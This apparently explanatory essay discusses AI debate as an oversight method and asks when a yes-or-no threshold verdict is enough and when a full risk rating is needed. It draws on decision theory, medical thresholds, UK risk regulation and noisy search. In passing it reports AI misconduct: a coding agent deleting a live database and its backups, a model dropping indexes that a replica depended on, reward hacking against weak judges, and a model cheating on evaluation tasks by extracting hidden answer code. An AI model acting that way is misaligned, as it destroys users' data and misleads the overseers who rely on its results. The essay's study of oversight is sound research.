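# When one threshold debate is enough and when oversight needs a full rating

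## What is a threshold debate, and how does it differ from a rating?

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side won. In a threshold debate, the two sides dispute whether a quantity is below a fixed level, and the judge answers yes or no. A rating estimates the quantity itself, to a stated precision. "The chance that this change damages the system is below 1%" is a threshold verdict, and "the chance is 0.3%, give or take 0.1" is a rating. The rating gives more information but usually takes more work to produce.

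Debate is meant for work that people cannot check by looking at it. Developers often train a model by rewarding outputs that people approve of, which works only while approval matches quality. In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this training to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. The project involves many choices with several plausible answers, as well as unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and its code directly.

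In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the judge with a second system that wins by exposing faults in the first. Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they regard as an empirical matter. They also draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a single proposed answer. If the same judge watches a debate between perfect players, it can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. In their only experiment, which was small, a neural network that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. It was correct 88.9% of the time when two debaters, each committed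 in advance to a digit, chose the six pixels.

### One debate from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's database proposes a change while customers are using the database. The change has probability v of doing serious damage, and the company will accept a risk below a threshold of t = 1%.

Companies already run this kind of risk. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that in April 2026 a coding agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent deleted a storage volume that it mistook for a test copy. This erased the live database and its recent backups in nine seconds, and the cloud provider's interface did not require confirmation.

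Less dramatic changes can also go wrong in ways that a reviewer would miss. *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), a test by PostgresAI, a company that sells database tools, gives an example involving indexes, which are lookup structures that speed up searches. Each database server counts how often its own queries use each index, so an index with a count of zero on the main server may still be used heavily by a second server that holds a copy of the data. One of the models tested deleted indexes that looked unused on the main server and crippled the second server.

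Suppose the agent proposes to delete an index with a usage count of zero. In the zero-sum game that Irving and his co-authors set out, both debaters receive the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Here the question is whether v is below 1%. Alice says it is, and Bob says it isn't. Alice points to the count of zero. Bob replies that the count covers only the main server, and that the second server uses the index for customers' searches. Alice answers that those searches moved to a different table last month. The dispute now depends on whether the second server's own counter shows recent use, which the judge can look up. If that counter is climbing, Bob wins and the company blocks the change.

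The judge in this story never worked out v and never heard about disk space, locks or the state of the backups. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a debate about where to go on holiday: Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has lost. One debate follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only because strong opponents chose it. Bob attacked where he thought Alice was weakest, so if he is bad at finding weak places, a win for Alice is only weak evidence about the rest of the tree.

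Debates do not narrow to a specific point on their own. In early free-text debates, Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest side dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and changed the subject, so they wrote rules. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the last round, which should concern something very specific, and that decision settles the entire debate. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

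*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single alleged error, and the judge checks only that spot. The paper proves that for a circuit (a network of simple logic gates), the judge needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. The proof covers functions whose output is yes or no, and Li and colleagues also base their theory on yes-or-no problems. A threshold question already has this form, but a rating must first be broken into yes-or-no questions.

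### In training and at the moment of use

The original proposal used debate for training. The debaters improve by playing against copies of themselves, with the verdict as the reward, and after training the system can answer without a debate. For a system that acts in the world, Irving and his co-authors envisaged one debate per action during training.

Some years passed before anyone showed that training a capable model through debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was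 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. This modest gain depended on a word limit for the critic, which otherwise won nearly every debate by writing at greater length.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants debate to continue after training. In its sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), an AI agent does research inside a closed data centre. Any of the agent's actions can be debated, for example on whether it is the right next step, and the verdicts are used for further training. The agent's final paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

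The second kind of check is a gate, and so is the decision about the index. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* describes the overseer at deployment as often being a person who decides whether to accept one model's answer, which is a yes-or-no choice. PostgresAI's own design is a gate without a debate. One model proposes a change, a deterministic program rehearses it on a copy of the database, and another model reads the results and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. When the company replayed past changes, rehearsal and review together stopped 12 of 13 harmful changes and let through 377 of 378 others. The harmful change that got through is a false pass, a verdict that accepts what the overseer should reject. A false block is the reverse error. The company calls the replay retrospective and in-sample, so the figures illustrate how a gate works but don't show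 how well this one would do on new changes.

### A verdict, a comparison or a rating

For a threshold verdict on the index, an overseer could ask whether v is below 1%. The closest thing in current experiments is a verdict on whether an answer is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Adding the critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

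Correctness has no magnitude, but the 2018 paper also includes debates about magnitudes. One of its diagrams shows a small game tree and a debate over whether the game's value is at most 4. The player who wants a low value proves that it is by steering play towards an outcome worth 4 or 2, and nobody has to establish the game's exact value.

The overseer could instead ask the agent for two proposals to compare, such as deleting the index tonight or first logging its use on every server for a week. Each debater defends one proposal, and the judge picks the better one. In training, the winning debater receives a reward of +1 and the losing debater −1. The two proposals become a preference pair, an example that teaches the agent to produce the preferred sort of output. The Alaska and Bali debate has this form. A comparison ranks the proposals but doesn't show whether either is acceptable. If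 the risks are 4% and 6%, the better proposal still carries four times the risk that the company will accept. If they are 0.1% and 0.5%, both proposals are acceptable.

The overseer could instead ask for a rating, a figure for v. Some monitoring already uses such figures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, lists tools against misuse, including language models that output a probability of harm. Debate can also produce a figure, through either bisection or claim and challenge. Bisection is a series of threshold debates that each halve the range in which v can lie. In claim and challenge, one side states a value and the other may dispute it.

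A good enough rating makes the other two requests unnecessary, since anyone can compare 0.3% with a 1% threshold or with the rating of a rival proposal. But the rating has to be precise enough to settle the comparison. If it is 0.9%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, the true value could be above or below 1%, and the overseer would still need the threshold debate.

### Magnitude, confidence and margin

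The magnitude, the judge's confidence and the margin are easy to mix up, especially because the first two are probabilities. The magnitude, v, is the risk itself. Of a thousand such changes made under the same conditions, nine end in serious damage, so v is 0.9%. The judge's confidence is how sure the judge is that v is below t. The margin is the distance between v and t, here 0.1 percentage points.

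A judge may be 99% sure that a change's risk is below 1% when the risk is 0.9%. This means the judge has very good evidence that the change passes, but it passes only narrowly, and the judge's confidence doesn't make it any safer.

The judge's confidence that v is below t depends on both the margin and how precisely the judge knows v. Suppose the judge's uncertainty about v follows a bell curve around a best estimate m, with standard deviation s. Then the judge's confidence is Φ((t − m)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With m at 0.9%, the judge reaches 99% confidence only if s is as small as 0.043 percentage points. With m at 0.5%, an s five times as large gives the same confidence, but with that larger s and m at 0.9%, the judge would be only 68% sure. So a report of "99% sure" could come from precise knowledge of a narrow margin or rough knowledge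 of a wide one, and the overseer cannot tell which from the number alone.

A judge who leans towards "below" may still find the risk unacceptable. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the index is unused everywhere, with v at 0.01%, and 40% likely that something depends on it, with v at 5%. Asked which is more likely, the judge would vote "below 1%", but their overall probability of damage is 0.6 × 0.01% + 0.4 × 5%, or about 2%.

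Debate experiments can collect numbers that measure confidence in a verdict and are not ratings. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, then scored their confidence from 0 to 100. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, with mixed results for AI judges. Verdicts that judges gave with high confidence after a debate were more often right, so the score is useful information about the verdict, but it is not a rating because the statements had no magnitude to rate.

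The reward that Kenton and colleagues used can be misread in the same way. They sampled the judge's yes-or-no verdict eight times and averaged the results, so a solution with six favourable votes earned 0.75. That score shows how the judge leans, not that the solution is three-quarters correct. In the database example, six of eight votes for "below 1%" would give 0.75 whether v was 0.9% or 0.001%. The votes might split more evenly when v is close to 1%, so the average could partly reflect the margin. But they would also split more evenly when the debaters argued badly or the judge was careless.

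### What the verdict is for

How much the overseer loses by asking only for a verdict depends on how the verdict is used. If the company only wants to know whether the agent may delete the index tonight, "below 1%" may be all it needs. But if it also rewards the agent for every proposal that passes, a proposal with a risk of 0.9% earns as much as one with a risk of 0.001%, and the agent has no reason to look for the safer one. If three proposals pass and the company can carry out only one, it can't use the verdicts to choose between them. And if the company tightens its acceptable level to 0.1% next year, it can't tell from old passes at 1% which changes it would still allow.

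To judge when a single threshold debate is enough and when the overseer needs the full rating, we have to rely largely on decision theory, statistics and complexity theory, and only partly on tests of debate itself. No published experiment appears to have compared the two with the same judges and the same cases.

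## When does a yes-or-no answer settle the decision?

Suppose the company has two choices tonight. It can let the agent delete the index, or it can block the deletion. If it allows the deletion and nothing goes wrong, it gains B, because the database no longer has to keep the index up to date. If the deletion does serious damage, the company loses H. Blocking changes nothing, so its value is 0. With a probability of damage v, allowing is worth on average

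(1 − v)B − vH = B − v(B + H).

The company should allow the deletion when this is greater than 0, which happens when v is below

t = B/(B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 99, t is 1/100, the 1% used in the example so far. If the damage H were 999 instead, t would be 0.1%.

Once the company knows which side of t the risk is on, the exact figure can't change what it does. Allowing the deletion is worth 0.999 if v is 0.001% and 0.1 if v is 0.9%. The company would much prefer the first case, but allowing the deletion is the best choice in both.

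Decision theorists value information by how much it improves the choices people make with it. Suppose the agent's proposals come in four equally common kinds, with risks of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and the company can't tell them apart. Allowing them is worth 0.9, 0.5, −1 and −4 respectively, or −0.9 on average, so without more information the company should block everything and earn nothing. If it gets a correct verdict on whether each proposal's risk is above 1%, it allows the first two kinds, blocks the others, and earns (0.9 + 0.5)/4 = 0.35 per proposal. A perfect rating would lead to the same choices and the same 0.35, so adding one to the verdict is worth nothing, and the company loses by paying for it. This assumes the verdicts are correct, and a wrong one costs more the further the risk v is from the threshold t.

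The verdict also has to be about the overall probability of damage, and not about whether the index is probably unused.

### The same rule in medicine

Doctors have used this reasoning for half a century. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer first described a treatment threshold in 1975. A doctor who cannot run any more tests has to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. B is what a sick patient gains from treatment, H is what a healthy patient loses from it, and the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

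1/(1 + B/H) = H/(B + H).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. The doctor's probability is the chance that acting will help, while the company's is the chance that acting will cause damage. To put the company's rule in the same form as the doctor's, the company should allow the deletion when the chance of no damage is above 99%.

A test is worth running only if its result could change the treatment. Suppose a doctor who treats above 10% thinks a patient is 60% likely to be ill, and a test could move that figure to 45% or 80%. The doctor would prescribe the same drug after either result. Similarly, if Alice and Bob agree that the risk of deleting the index is between 0.01% and 0.3%, the company doesn't need them to narrow that thirtyfold range as long as its threshold lies outside it.

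Doctors have not used the threshold rule widely, partly because its thresholds often look implausible next to what doctors do. Djulbegovic and his co-authors attribute some of the gap to double counting. They consider patients who have had a blood clot and may need to stay on a drug that prevents another one but can cause bleeding. If the doctor uses the chance of a second clot both as the probability of disease and to work out how much harm the disease does, the doctor counts that chance twice. They avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain. The doctor then continues the drug if the untreated risk of another clot is greater than the harm from the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. For example, if the drug causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 2.5%.

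The company could make the same mistake with H, which has to be the loss when damage happens. Suppose the accountants instead supply the average loss per deletion, 0.99, which already includes a 1% chance of damage. The formula then gives t = 1/1.99, and the company accepts risks of up to 50%.

### What the argument needs

A verdict is as good as a rating if:

1. the overseer has only two actions to choose from;
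2. the net value of acting changes sign only once as v rises;
3. the overseer knows t before the debate;
4. t doesn't depend on other decisions that are still pending;
5. nobody will use the magnitude later.

If a decision fails any of these, the overseer may need only a second threshold or a better-worded question, or may need a full rating.

### A third option

The company can often go ahead with safeguards. Suppose an engineer can stand by to rebuild the index, which lowers the value of the deletion by 0.2 but prevents nine in ten cases of serious damage. Allowing the deletion without the engineer is still worth 1 − 100v, blocking it is still worth 0, and allowing it with the engineer on standby is worth 0.8 − 10v.

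The company's best choice is now to allow the deletion outright if v is below about 0.22%, use the engineer if v is between 0.22% and 8%, and block the deletion if v is higher. The old threshold of 1% falls inside the range where using the engineer is best, so a verdict on whether v is above or below 1% doesn't settle the decision. If v is 0.9% and the company allows the deletion because v is below 1%, it earns 0.1 instead of the 0.71 it could have earned by using the engineer. If v is 5% and the company blocks the deletion, it earns nothing, while using the engineer would have earned 0.3.

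The company should ask about 0.22% and 8% instead. One debate may still be enough, since an answer of "below 0.22%" or "above 8%" would settle the decision. Each further option adds at most one threshold, because each option's value is linear in v. But if the company is choosing from a sliding scale, such as how many hours an engineer should spend on checks, it would need so many thresholds that it might as well ask for a rating.

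Gathering more evidence is a third option. In Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the doctor can withhold treatment, treat, or test first and follow the result. This gives two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and tests in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to derive both thresholds from the original one and the accuracy of the test.

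Suppose the original threshold is a 10% chance of disease, and a free, harmless test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine, which can lift a patient above 10% only if the patient started above about 1.2%. A negative result divides the odds by nine, which can bring a patient below 10% only if the patient started below 50%. The test therefore replaces the single threshold with two, at about 1.2% and 50%, and can change the decision only for patients who start between them.

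An overseer of AI agents can nearly always gather more information before deciding. If an agent asks to delete a database index, for example, the company could log the use of the index on every server for a week, or rehearse the deletion on a copy of the database. So even a decision that ends in "allow" or "block" often starts with a third option, which is to investigate first.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises planning authorities on new housing near hazardous chemical plants. For most housing, HSE advises against permission if a resident's risk of death would be more than 10 in a million per year, and raises no safety objection if it would be less than 1 in a million. Between the two, it assesses the case in more detail, considering how many people would live there, how vulnerable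 they are and how long they would be exposed. HSE gives two kinds of advice, but it uses two cut-offs because it can also do this detailed assessment before deciding which to give.

### A zone where the magnitude still matters

HSE's general framework for tolerating risk also has two limits, but the size of the risk still matters between them. Above the upper limit, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. For the risk of death, HSE sets this limit at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for the public. Below 1 in a million per year, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually require further action to reduce it. HSE describes these figures as guidelines to be read with common sense.

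Between the limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must adopt any safety measure whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to its benefit, and to work that out, the operator needs to know how large the risk is. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and which it has since withdrawn, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. HSE also expected operators to spend more than the benefit when the risk was high. The ratio of cost to benefit started at 1 and rose as the risk approached the upper limit, where one suggestion was a maximum of 10.

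For example, a machine guard could halve workers' risk of death for ten years in two factories with 20 workers each. In the first factory, each worker's risk is 1 in 2,000 per year. The guard would prevent 0.05 deaths on average, a benefit of £82,500, and at a ratio of 10 the operator would have to pay up to £825,000 for it. In the second, the risk is 1 in 200,000 per year, the benefit is £825, and the operator would have to pay little more than that. Both risks are between the two limits, so threshold verdicts at those limits would be the same for both factories.

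But if the operator is considering one guard at a known price, the only choice is again whether to fit it. If the guard costs £33,000 and the ratio is 2, the operator of either factory must fit it when the yearly risk is above 1 in 10,000. A threshold debate at that level would settle the question. The rating becomes useful when the operator has a long list of possible measures, each with its own threshold, because a single precise figure for the risk can settle whether to adopt each one.

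### A value that changes sign twice

With fixed B and H, the value of allowing an action falls steadily as the risk rises, so it can cross zero only once. With other quantities, the value can cross zero more than once. Suppose the agent proposes a new limit, v, on the share of the server's memory that the database may use. At 5%, searches become slow. At 30%, the change helps, and at 95%, the server runs out of memory and crashes. A verdict that v is below 40% would let through the harmful 5% setting.

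The company still doesn't need a rating. It could ask two threshold questions, or one yes-or-no question about a range, such as whether v is between 20% and 40%. In a debate about the range, Bob can attack whichever end he thinks is weaker. More generally, when there are only two actions, the company can always ask directly whether allowing is worth more than blocking.

### A level that nobody knows yet

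The company may not know how much the damage would cost. Suppose the loss, H, is equally likely to be 49, if the latest backup works, or 199, if it doesn't. If nobody will check the backup before the deletion, the company should use the average loss, 124, which gives t = 1/125, or 0.8%. One threshold debate at 0.8% is then enough, despite the uncertainty about H.

But if an engineer will test the backup tomorrow, a verdict at 1% today may turn out to be useless, because the threshold will then be 2% if the backup works and 0.5% if it doesn't. If the verdict is "above 1%" and the backup works, the company can't tell whether v is an acceptable 1.5% or an unacceptable 3%. It would do better to wait for the test before holding the debate. If it can't wait, it could ask today whether v is below 0.5%, since a risk that low is acceptable whatever the engineer finds.

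In medicine the threshold varies a lot, and there is no agreed method for setting it. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a threshold that depends on how ill the patient is and changes as the patient gets better or worse. The threshold also depends on the patient's values. In the version by Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who thinks a serious bleed is twice as bad as a clot has twice the threshold for taking the drug as a patient who thinks they are equally bad. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* combines the probability of disease with the value that patients place on their current health, so one cut-off for the probability doesn't suit every patient.

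A debate could cover both quantities by asking whether the expected gain from allowing an action exceeds the expected loss. This is still a yes-or-no question, but the judge has to decide how bad the damage would be as well as how likely it is. That may be easy for damage to the company, which can count lost customers. But people may reasonably disagree about how much weight harm to the public deserves, and it seems unwise to leave that to whichever judge hears the debate.

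Governments can also change t. HSE wrote on its guidance page of June 2025 that it doesn't intend to change the principles of its framework. But the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, the government announced that it is implementing the review's recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027.

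### Rival proposals

Suppose the company's engineers can supervise only one change per night. Allowing the deletion now means giving up the best rival change, whose net value is W. The company should allow the deletion only if B − v(B + H) is greater than W, so the threshold becomes

t = (B − W)/(B + H).

If the rival has the same B and H and a risk of 0.2%, W is 0.8 and t falls from 1% to 0.2%, the rival's own risk. If the rival's risk is 0.7%, t is 0.7%. The company can't set the threshold without a figure for the rival, so it is choosing between candidates.

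### Risks that add up

Two hundred deletions that each have just under a 1% risk of serious damage all pass a 1% threshold. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does serious damage is about 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If each deletion's risk were 0.01% instead, that chance would be about 2%, but the company would have the same 200 passes.

Even with an 87% chance of damage, whether the 1% level is too lenient depends on how the losses combine. If every success earns 1 and every failure costs 99, regardless of what happened before, 1% is the right level. At exactly 1%, the company can expect 198 successes and two failures, so the gains and losses cancel out. The level is too lenient if the first serious failure would bankrupt the company, or if the owners will accept no more than a 5% chance of any serious failure this year.

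To keep 200 equally risky deletions under a 5% ceiling, the company would have to lower t to about 0.026%. It would need to know the number of deletions in advance, and it would block some valuable deletions at 0.03% even if others were far below the threshold. It could instead keep a running total, but it would have to count each pass at a 1% threshold as 1%. Five passes would reach the ceiling, even if each deletion had a true risk of 0.01% and the real total was 0.05%. With ratings, the company could add up figures much closer to the true risks.

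The risks may also not be independent. If all 200 deletions rely on the same belief about how the second server works, and that belief is wrong, they might all fail together. The chance of any failure could then be as low as 1%, but a failure would mean that all 200 deletions caused damage. The expected number of failures would still be two.

HSE limits total risk in addition to the risk to each individual. It recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that the public won't accept, as reactions to railway disasters have shown. For a single major industrial site, it proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

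An AI overseer could similarly hold a threshold debate about a whole batch, asking whether the chance that any of the 200 deletions causes serious damage is below 5%. To defend a "yes", Alice would probably have to estimate the risk of individual deletions or groups of them, and Bob could dispute her estimates. The judge would still give a single verdict, but the debaters would have done part of the work of rating the deletions.

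### A verdict without a reliable rating

Sometimes an overseer can reach a verdict even when nobody can produce a good rating. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

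METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Its tasks were also too short for such a capable model. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development, because other benchmark results shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that it was not significantly better than the best existing systems at software and research tasks.

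METR could reach its conclusion because the threshold, full automation of AI research, is presumably much higher than a time horizon of 16 hours. Its three estimates fall on both sides of 16 hours, so they wouldn't have settled whether the model exceeded that level. METR didn't express the full-automation threshold in hours, so a reader can't calculate how far below it the model was.

METR's staff also reached their verdict by reading the evidence themselves, with no debate, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says this review didn't change any of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The case is therefore good evidence that experts are sometimes willing to give a verdict without a usable rating, but weaker evidence that such verdicts are right.

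### When someone needs the magnitude later

The company may want to reuse a debate's result after tonight's decision, for instance to reward the agent in training or to apply a stricter limit next year. METR, for example, reused measurements of earlier models when it based its judgement partly on a trend. If researchers had recorded only that each earlier model could not fully automate AI research, every entry would have been the same and METR would have had no trend to use.

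People who track AI progress may also need to know how close a model is to the threshold. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside a developer. Two developers could both truthfully report that their research is not fully automated, even if one's research has become twice as fast and the other's ten times as fast.

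## How many debates does one threshold question save?

Suppose first that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the company wants to know v, the risk of deleting the index, to within one percentage point. The risk could fall in any of 100 one-point intervals. With bisection, the company debates whether v is below 50%, then, depending on the result, whether it is below 25% or 75%, and so on. Seven debates are enough because 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 100. A single threshold debate replaces all seven.

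Percentage points are a poor scale for small risks, though. If v is 0.3%, the seven debates are about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on down to 0.78%, and the company learns only that v is below 0.78%. It would have learned nearly as much from one question at 1%. To tell 0.3% from 0.003%, the company should divide the range by ratios. If it knows only that v is between one in a million and 1, and wants a final range whose top is at most twice its bottom, five debates are enough, because there are about 20 doublings between one in a million and 1 and five debates can separate 32 intervals. With v at 0.3%, the debates go as follows.

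| Question | Verdict | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Is v below 0.1%? | No | 0.1% to 100% |
| Is v below 3.2%? | Yes | 0.1% to 3.2% |
| Is v below 0.56%? | Yes | 0.1% to 0.56% |
| Is v below 0.24%? | No | 0.24% to 0.56% |
| Is v below 0.37%? | Yes | 0.24% to 0.37% |

With a perfect judge, asking only about the 1% threshold saves four to six debates. The saving grows slowly as the rating becomes more precise. Placing v in an interval of 0.1 percentage points takes 10 debates, and placing it in an interval of 0.01 points takes 14.

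### Krentel's count of yes-or-no questions

Complexity theorists have studied the same gap between a threshold question and a value. They count how many questions an algorithm has to ask an oracle, an imagined device that instantly and correctly answers any yes-or-no question in NP. A standard problem is to find the length of the shortest tour through a set of cities. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT* describes how an algorithm can do this by bisection, asking whether the shortest tour is at most k for various values of k.

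In 1988 Mark Krentel used the number of questions to separate optimisation problems that had looked equally hard. Chang, a computer scientist who later extended this work to approximation, gives two examples. Finding the length of the shortest tour takes a number of questions that grows polynomially with the number of cities. Finding the size of the largest clique, the largest group in a network whose members are all directly connected to each other, takes a number that grows only logarithmically with the network's size.

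The number of threshold questions needed depends on how long the answer can be. In a network of 1,000 people, the largest clique has between 1 and 1,000 members, so ten questions find its size. If the distances between 1,000 cities are whole numbers with up to 1,000 binary digits each, the length of a tour can have 1,010 binary digits, and bisection needs one question per digit. Krentel's theorem, which *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) restates, also gives a converse. For any reasonably well-behaved number z, whatever an algorithm can compute with z questions, it can also compute from a single optimum value of z binary digits with a little extra work. Finding such values is therefore as hard in general as asking z questions, and under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, there is no general shortcut.

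Finding a rough value takes far fewer questions than finding the exact one. Chang, Gasarch and Lund (2007) show that about log₂(logₖ n) questions are enough to find the size of the largest clique among n people to within a factor of k. For a million people, the exact size takes 20 questions, but the size to within a factor of two takes only five, because there are about 20 doublings between one and a million and five yes-or-no questions can pick out one of them. They also prove that no method can save more than a constant number of further questions unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP).

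If each threshold debate works like one question to the oracle, the company saves roughly one debate for each binary digit it doesn't need from the rating. The comparison is imperfect because judges, unlike the oracle, are sometimes wrong.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose the judge gets each debate right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The judge gets all seven debates of a plain bisection right only 0.8⁷ of the time, or 21%. Bisection discards half of the remaining range after every verdict, so after one wrong verdict it can never find v.

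The company can repeat each debate and take the majority verdict. For one threshold question, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of seven about 97%, so reaching 95% takes seven debates. A full rating by bisection has seven steps, and to get them all right with 95% probability, each step must be right more than 99% of the time. That takes 13 debates per step, or 91 in total. The rating therefore takes 13 times as many debates as the threshold question, compared with seven times as many if debates never gave the wrong verdict. If a judge spends ten minutes on each debate, the limit that Barnes and colleagues set in their experiments, the threshold question takes 70 minutes and the rating takes about 15 hours.

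But a fixed number of repeats wastes debates, because the first few verdicts often agree. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a rule that stops once the evidence is strong enough. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, each verdict multiplies the odds in favour of its side by four. The company can stop when one side is three verdicts ahead, which gives odds of 64 to 1. This takes about five debates on average and is right more than 98% of the time. The same rule helps bisection even more. If the company waits at each step until one side is four verdicts ahead, the whole search takes about 46 debates on average, and all seven steps are right 97% of the time.

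The company can also search without discarding any intervals. It gives each of the 100 intervals an equal probability and asks about the middle. If the verdict is "below 50%", the probability of each interval below 50% rises from 1% to 1.6%, and that of each interval above falls to 0.4%. The company then asks about the point that now has half of the probability on each side. If an early verdict was wrong, later verdicts shift the probability back.

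Information theory gives a rough minimum for the number of debates. If the judge errs with probability p, each verdict carries at most

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about v. This is 0.28 bits when p is 20%. Identifying one interval out of 100 takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so as Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, explain, an ideal search should take about log₂(n)/I(p) debates. Here that is 24.

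No overseer should budget for 24, though, because this figure leaves out the cost of becoming confident in the answer. In 1974 Burnashev and Zigangirov proved that a search like the one above can find the right interval, with a probability of error of at most δ, in an average of at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p))/I(p)

debates, assuming that every interval is equally likely at the start. For 100 intervals and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 47. Gu and Xu's more recent bounds come to about 30, but they ignore smaller terms that could matter when n is only 100. So a rating probably costs about six to nine times as much as a threshold question that takes five debates.

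Burnashev and Zigangirov published a method for noisy search in Russian, and algorithms researchers overlooked it for decades. Ben Or and Hassidim apparently didn't know about it when they announced an optimal method in *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning* (2008). Dereniowski and his co-authors report two serious problems in Ben Or and Hassidim's proofs and supply a new proof that guarantees about 50 debates in this example.

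A cleverer method isn't always better in practice. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, designed two algorithms for which the number of questions grows more slowly with the length of the list than it does for bisection with repeats. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better of the two would need fewer questions than bisection with repeats only on lists of more than about 10 to the power of 10¹¹ items. Their own method needs fewer from about 1,000 items, and 2.3 times fewer for a billion. A company with 100 intervals loses little by using bisection and stopping early.

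### Mistakes that all the debates share

All these figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. In the index example, Alice may cite an outdated monitoring page to support her claim that searches have moved to another table. If Bob and the judge trust that page too, repeating the debate will produce the same mistake.

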